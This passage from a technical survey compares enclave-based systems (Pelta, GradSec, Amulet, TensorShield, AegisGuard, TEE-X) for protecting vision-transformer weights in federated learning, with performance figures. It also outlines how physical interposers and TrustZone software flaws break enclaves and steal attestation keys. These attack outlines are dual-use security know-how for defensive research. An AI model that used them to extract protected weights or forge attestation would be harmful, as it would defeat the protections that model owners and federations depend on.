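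*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of v₁. It reports an experiment that ran DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, inside TrustZone on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. One image took 4.43 seconds with simple code and 1.80 seconds with instructions that process four numbers at once. DeiT-Small needs about 4.6 billion multiplications for a 224-pixel image, so the enclave performed between 1 and 2.6 billion a second. At those speeds, Pelta's shield for ViT-L/16 would take between 0.06 and 0.15 seconds per image, far longer than the call.

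Training doubles the work in the enclave, because computing the gradient for the embedding matrix takes as many multiplications as the forward pass. Over the 2,500 training passes in the example, the shielded layers would take between 5 and 12 minutes. Queyrut and colleagues point out that federated learning usually runs while a device is idle, so its owner may not notice the delay. The server would still have to wait longer for the updates.

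### A federated round with secret weights

Pelta also limits the server to selecting devices with a working enclave, since any other device would have to hold the shielded weights in ordinary memory. GradSec, the TrustZone system for hiding training data, already selects clients this way. In *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, the server queries each device about its enclave before a round, drops those without one, and can use attestation to check the client's code.

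The server encrypts the shielded weights and sends them to each selected client's enclave, and sends the clear layers as usual. After local training, the enclave encrypts its new weights and passes them to the ordinary operating system, which sends them back to the server. For ViT-L/16, the encrypted weights amount to about 4 MB in each direction. The server decrypts the weights, averages them and starts the next round. Queyrut and colleagues suggest taking updates out of the enclave less often to save bandwidth.

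The client's own update is less secret than this procedure suggests. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch embedding matrix E is

∇_E L = Σᵢ xᵢᵀ · δᵢ

where xᵢ is a patch, written as a row of pixel values, and δᵢ the matching row of the boundary gradient. The client knows both. With plain gradient descent, it can therefore work out exactly how its enclave has changed E, and lacks only the value E started from.

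For this reason the server must never have released E unprotected, even in an early round. A client with an old copy could add its own updates to it and would be missing only the other clients' contributions to the average. The same problem rules out GradSec's moving window against evasion. This method changes which layers are protected from round to round, which makes it harder to infer private properties of the training data. If the first layers left the enclave for even one round, the client could copy them.

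### What training with enclaves has cost

GradSec was tested on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer, with LeNet-5, a five-layer network. The baseline was DarkneTZ, which can enclose only consecutive layers. To protect against both membership inference and the reconstruction of training images, DarkneTZ had to enclose layers 2 to 5, while GradSec enclosed only layers 2 and 5. This cut training time by 8.3% and the size of the trusted part of the system by 30%. With the moving window, GradSec trained 56.7% faster than DarkneTZ.

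These percentages don't measure how much slower GradSec is than unprotected training. Enclosing layers 2 and 5 does nothing against evasion, because layer 1 stays outside. The GradSec paper gives a lower estimate than Queyrut and colleagues of the secure memory available to a TrustZone application, at 3 to 5 MB. That would barely hold the shielded weights of ViT-L/16, not counting the image or any activations.

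PPFL, a 2021 system, trains the network inside TrustZone one layer at a time, so the enclave never holds the whole model. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, reports that PPFL makes training take three times as long and affects how well the model learns. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes GradSec as a considerably faster successor. Layer-by-layer training poorly suits transformer fine-tuning, which usually adapts all the layers together.

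Casella's own experiments used servers with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, so existing programs need few changes to run inside it. Three clients and a central server, each on a separate machine, trained two convolutional networks for 100 rounds. For comparison, Casella took results from an earlier study of SGX on older servers, which used Gramine, a software layer that lets ordinary programs run in an SGX enclave. The table gives total training times on CIFAR-10.

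| Setup | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Small |
|---|---|---|
| TDX servers, no protection | 70 min | 57 min |
| TDX virtual machine | 78 min | 67 min |
| TDX virtual machine, encrypted connections | 86 min | 71 min |
| SGX servers, no protection | 121 min | 98 min |
| Gramine without the enclave | 213 min | 114 min |
| Gramine in an SGX enclave | 216 min | 144 min |
| Gramine in an SGX enclave, encrypted connections | 233 min | 157 min |

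With TDX, full protection increased training time by about a quarter. The largest increase across the three datasets was 47%, for MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With SGX, training took between 1.6 and 2.1 times as long.

Casella attributes the difference to SGX's constant switching between the enclave and the rest of the system. For ResNet-18, however, the table suggests that Gramine was the main cause, since Gramine alone raised the time from 121 to 213 minutes and turning on the enclave added only 3 more. Anyone building a partition for SGX should therefore measure the supporting software separately from the enclave.

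Sending encrypted weights took little time. When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with TDX and encrypted connections, communication took 2.7 seconds of each round of about 50 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds without protection. ResNet-18's weights take up 43 MB, over ten times as much as Pelta would have to encrypt for ViT-L/16. Phones have much slower connections, but they would have to send the whole model even without Pelta.

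### Systems that enclose other parts of the model

Frequent crossings of the enclave boundary slow execution. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that Slalom, an early system that returns to the enclave for every nonlinear layer, made ResNet-18 run 14 times slower than without protection. Systems that enclose one consecutive block of layers, as Pelta does, need a fixed number of enclave calls regardless of the network's depth.

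Amulet also needs only two visits per inference, one to disguise the input and one to recover the result. Between them, the whole model runs on the graphics processor in disguised form. Each weight matrix Wᵢ becomes

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · Wᵢ · Qᵢ

where the Q's are secret random matrices. Multiplying two neighbouring layers cancels the Q between them, so the calculation still comes out right at the end. The enclave also subtracts a fresh random mask from every input, which is meant to stop an attacker from learning the weights by submitting chosen images. Nonlinear layers need a more elaborate disguise and account for most of the extra work.

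On a laptop with SGX and a GeForce RTX 2070 Super, inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model. Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave, which implies that running everything there took roughly 20 to 40 times as long as the unprotected model.

Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof warrants some caution, because ArrowCloak's designers also offered a mathematical argument and other researchers broke ArrowCloak within a year. Amulet also protects only inference. Training changes the weights at every step, so the enclave would have to disguise the model again each time. Disguising BERT-base takes 4.2 seconds, which would add about three hours over 2,500 steps.

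TensorShield, by Sun and colleagues, encloses or disguises individual weight matrices chosen for their value to a thief. It gives each matrix k the score

Iₖ = (importance for training) × (1 − cos(aₖ, bₖ))

Here aₖ describes the parts of an image that matrix k responds to in the private model, and bₖ describes the same for the matching matrix in the public model it came from. If both matrices respond to the same parts, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, since a thief could use the public matrix instead.

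This rule would probably leave a patch embedding outside the enclave if fine-tuning had barely changed it, whereas Pelta always puts it inside.

Sun and colleagues tested TensorShield on two hardware platforms with four networks. On average it was 5.85 times faster than systems that shield every layer, with almost the same protection against model theft and membership inference. They mention that a thief could use a stolen copy to mislead a self-driving car, but they measure security only by the accuracy of the stolen copy and of membership inference.

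In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a partition that encloses all the LoRA matrices trained on private data. They add random noise during training to find which of these matrices are most useful for stealing the model, then enclose only those and shrink them. This makes inference two to three times faster than earlier partitions and cuts enclave memory by a factor of four. Stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the enclave held everything. But an evasion attacker could approximate the gradient by back-propagating through the public layers and leaving out the hidden matrices.

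### A whole transformer in TrustZone

Wilson and colleagues avoid partitioning altogether by compressing the model until all of it fits in the enclave. They replace a weight matrix w, which has n₁ rows and n₂ columns, with the product of two thinner matrices:

w ≈ A · B

where A has h columns and B has h rows. Each input vector then needs h(n₁ + n₂) multiplications instead of n₁n₂. For a matrix of 384 × 1,536, setting h to 154 halves the work.

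Some layers tolerate this better than others. Wilson and colleagues measure each layer's sensitivity by adding random noise to that layer alone and recording the drop in accuracy. They group the layers by sensitivity and give the sensitive groups a larger h. They then train the compressed model to reproduce the outputs of the original, and most of its weights shrink to four bits each.

DeiT-Small shrank from 82.7 MB to 3.5 MB, while its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 76.4% on ImageNet. The enclave's memory use peaked at 21.9 MB, so a complete small transformer fits within the 30 MB that Queyrut and colleagues cite for TrustZone and needs little more memory than Pelta's shield for ViT-L/16.

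The compressed model took 1.08 seconds per image in the enclave, and the original took 1.02 seconds on the Jetson's graphics processor. Wilson and colleagues call this on par, but the baseline seems far too slow. Running DeiT-Small in 1.02 seconds takes about 9 billion operations a second, less than 1% of the graphics processor's nominal peak. With well-tuned code outside the enclave, the gap would probably be much wider, as it was on Mao and colleagues' laptop.

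The comparison with partitioning doesn't depend on the graphics baseline. A conventional partition of the same network took 1.79 seconds, and a system that splits individual operations took 1.46. Running the whole uncompressed model in the enclave with faster instructions took 1.80 seconds, so the conventional partition saved almost no time. Another comparison by Wilson and colleagues gives 3.13 seconds for the whole model, and they do not reconcile the two figures. Partitioning may not be worthwhile on a device with a slow graphics processor and enough secure memory.

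The table compares these systems with Pelta. Only Pelta and TEE-X have results for evasion attacks, and success against model theft does not imply success against evasion.

| System | Hardware | What the enclave holds | Speed | Attacks considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelta | Simulated enclave | First layers | Not measured | Evasion |
| TEE-X | Jetson with TrustZone | Whole compressed model | 1.08 s, against 1.02 s unprotected | Evasion, changes to the weights in memory |
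| TensorShield | Mobile and small connected devices | Selected weight matrices, some disguised outside | 5.85 times faster than shielding all layers | Model theft, membership inference |
| AegisGuard | Enclave with graphics processor | Selected LoRA matrices | 2–3 times faster than earlier partitions | Model theft |
| Amulet | Laptop with SGX | Input and output steps, with the model disguised outside | 2.8–4.8 times unprotected time | Model theft, by mathematical proof |

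Wilson and colleagues tested evasion on DeiT-Base, a larger version of the network. A white-box attack succeeded in 99.4% of cases and a black-box attack in 60.0%. A defender who hides the entire model can expect this drop in success rate against that black-box attack, but stronger ones exist, such as RIBA.

### Virtual machines and graphics processors as enclaves

Lack of memory is now rarely a reason to partition a model on a server, because a protected virtual machine can use far more memory than a TrustZone enclave. Since its Hopper generation, Nvidia has also sold data-centre graphics processors with a protected mode. The virtual machine checks the graphics processor by attestation, agrees on keys with it, and encrypts the data that passes between them. In a federation, a hospital or bank with such a server could train the whole model in protected memory.

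Enclosing everything would hide the boundary activation and gradient from the client, though black-box attacks would still work. It would also let clients use adversarial training without seeing the altered images.

A protected virtual machine requires trusting more software than a small enclave does. Casella points out that TDX's trusted part includes the guest operating system, all its applications and the machine's administrators. This is acceptable in the usual cloud setting, because the customer runs the virtual machine and distrusts only the cloud provider. In federated learning with a dishonest client, the administrator may be the attacker. Before sending any weights, the server would have to attest the complete software image, including a configuration that lets nobody log in.

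Most enclave hardware with large secure memory is for cloud servers and does not support consumer devices such as phones and laptops, according to Mao and colleagues. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors. Some Android phones can run protected virtual machines, whose memory is not limited to a small fixed reserve, but none of the systems compared here uses them. For now, a federation of phones needs either a partitioned model or one small enough to fit in TrustZone.

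### When the attacker owns the hardware

Pelta's designers, Sun and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues all assume that the enclave is secure and leave out side channels. This assumption matters less for Pelta than for a system that encloses the whole model. A client can recover Pelta's patch embedding without breaking the hardware, whereas a successful hardware attack on a fully enclosed model turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one.

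Cloud enclaves mainly guard against attackers who control the software. In 2025, three research groups showed that an attacker who can also open the machine needs little equipment to attack an enclave. They placed a small device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and its main board.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
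| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Server SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Server SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. All three attacks need physical access to the server as well as control of its software. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside the scope of their enclaves' protection.

Besides reading protected data, WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that servers use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave, and the federation's server would send it the secret weights. TEE.fail also used this access to undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, without attacking the processors themselves.

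An outsider attacking a cloud server would first have to get into the data centre, but a dishonest organisation in a federation already has the server in its own building and could carry out these attacks there. The attacks do not carry over directly to phones, because phone makers usually solder the memory to the board or stack it on the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer. None of the three groups attacked TrustZone. However, many TrustZone devices don't encrypt their secure memory, so anyone who reached the memory connections could read the weights directly.

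Software flaws are a more practical route into a phone. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo broke TrustZone's isolation on a Nexus 6 using only software control of the processor's power management. In *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022), Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool extracted protected keys from Samsung's flagship phones through flaws in the company's TrustZone software. Both attacks required privileged access to the phone's ordinary operating system but no special equipment. Samsung has fixed the flaws, and neither group attacked a neural network. The results are still relevant to federated learning because a phone's owner can often gain privileged access and has plenty of time to use it.

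Side channels are a further risk, because an attacker may learn something about an enclosed network from the order in which it accesses memory, even if the contents stay encrypted. Mao and colleagues call side channels a critical concern and cite a successful attack on networks shielded by enclaves. They suggest existing countermeasures, such as randomising where data sits in memory, though these would increase the running time. A patch embedding's access pattern reveals little, since the embedding performs the same steps for every image.

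A server can reduce these risks by refusing devices with outdated firmware, because attestation reports usually include a version number. This shrinks the pool of clients, since many phones stop receiving updates while people still use them. Refusing old devices protects only weights the server has not yet sent. A client that keeps an old device offline, with the final model on it, can wait until someone publishes a flaw in its enclave.
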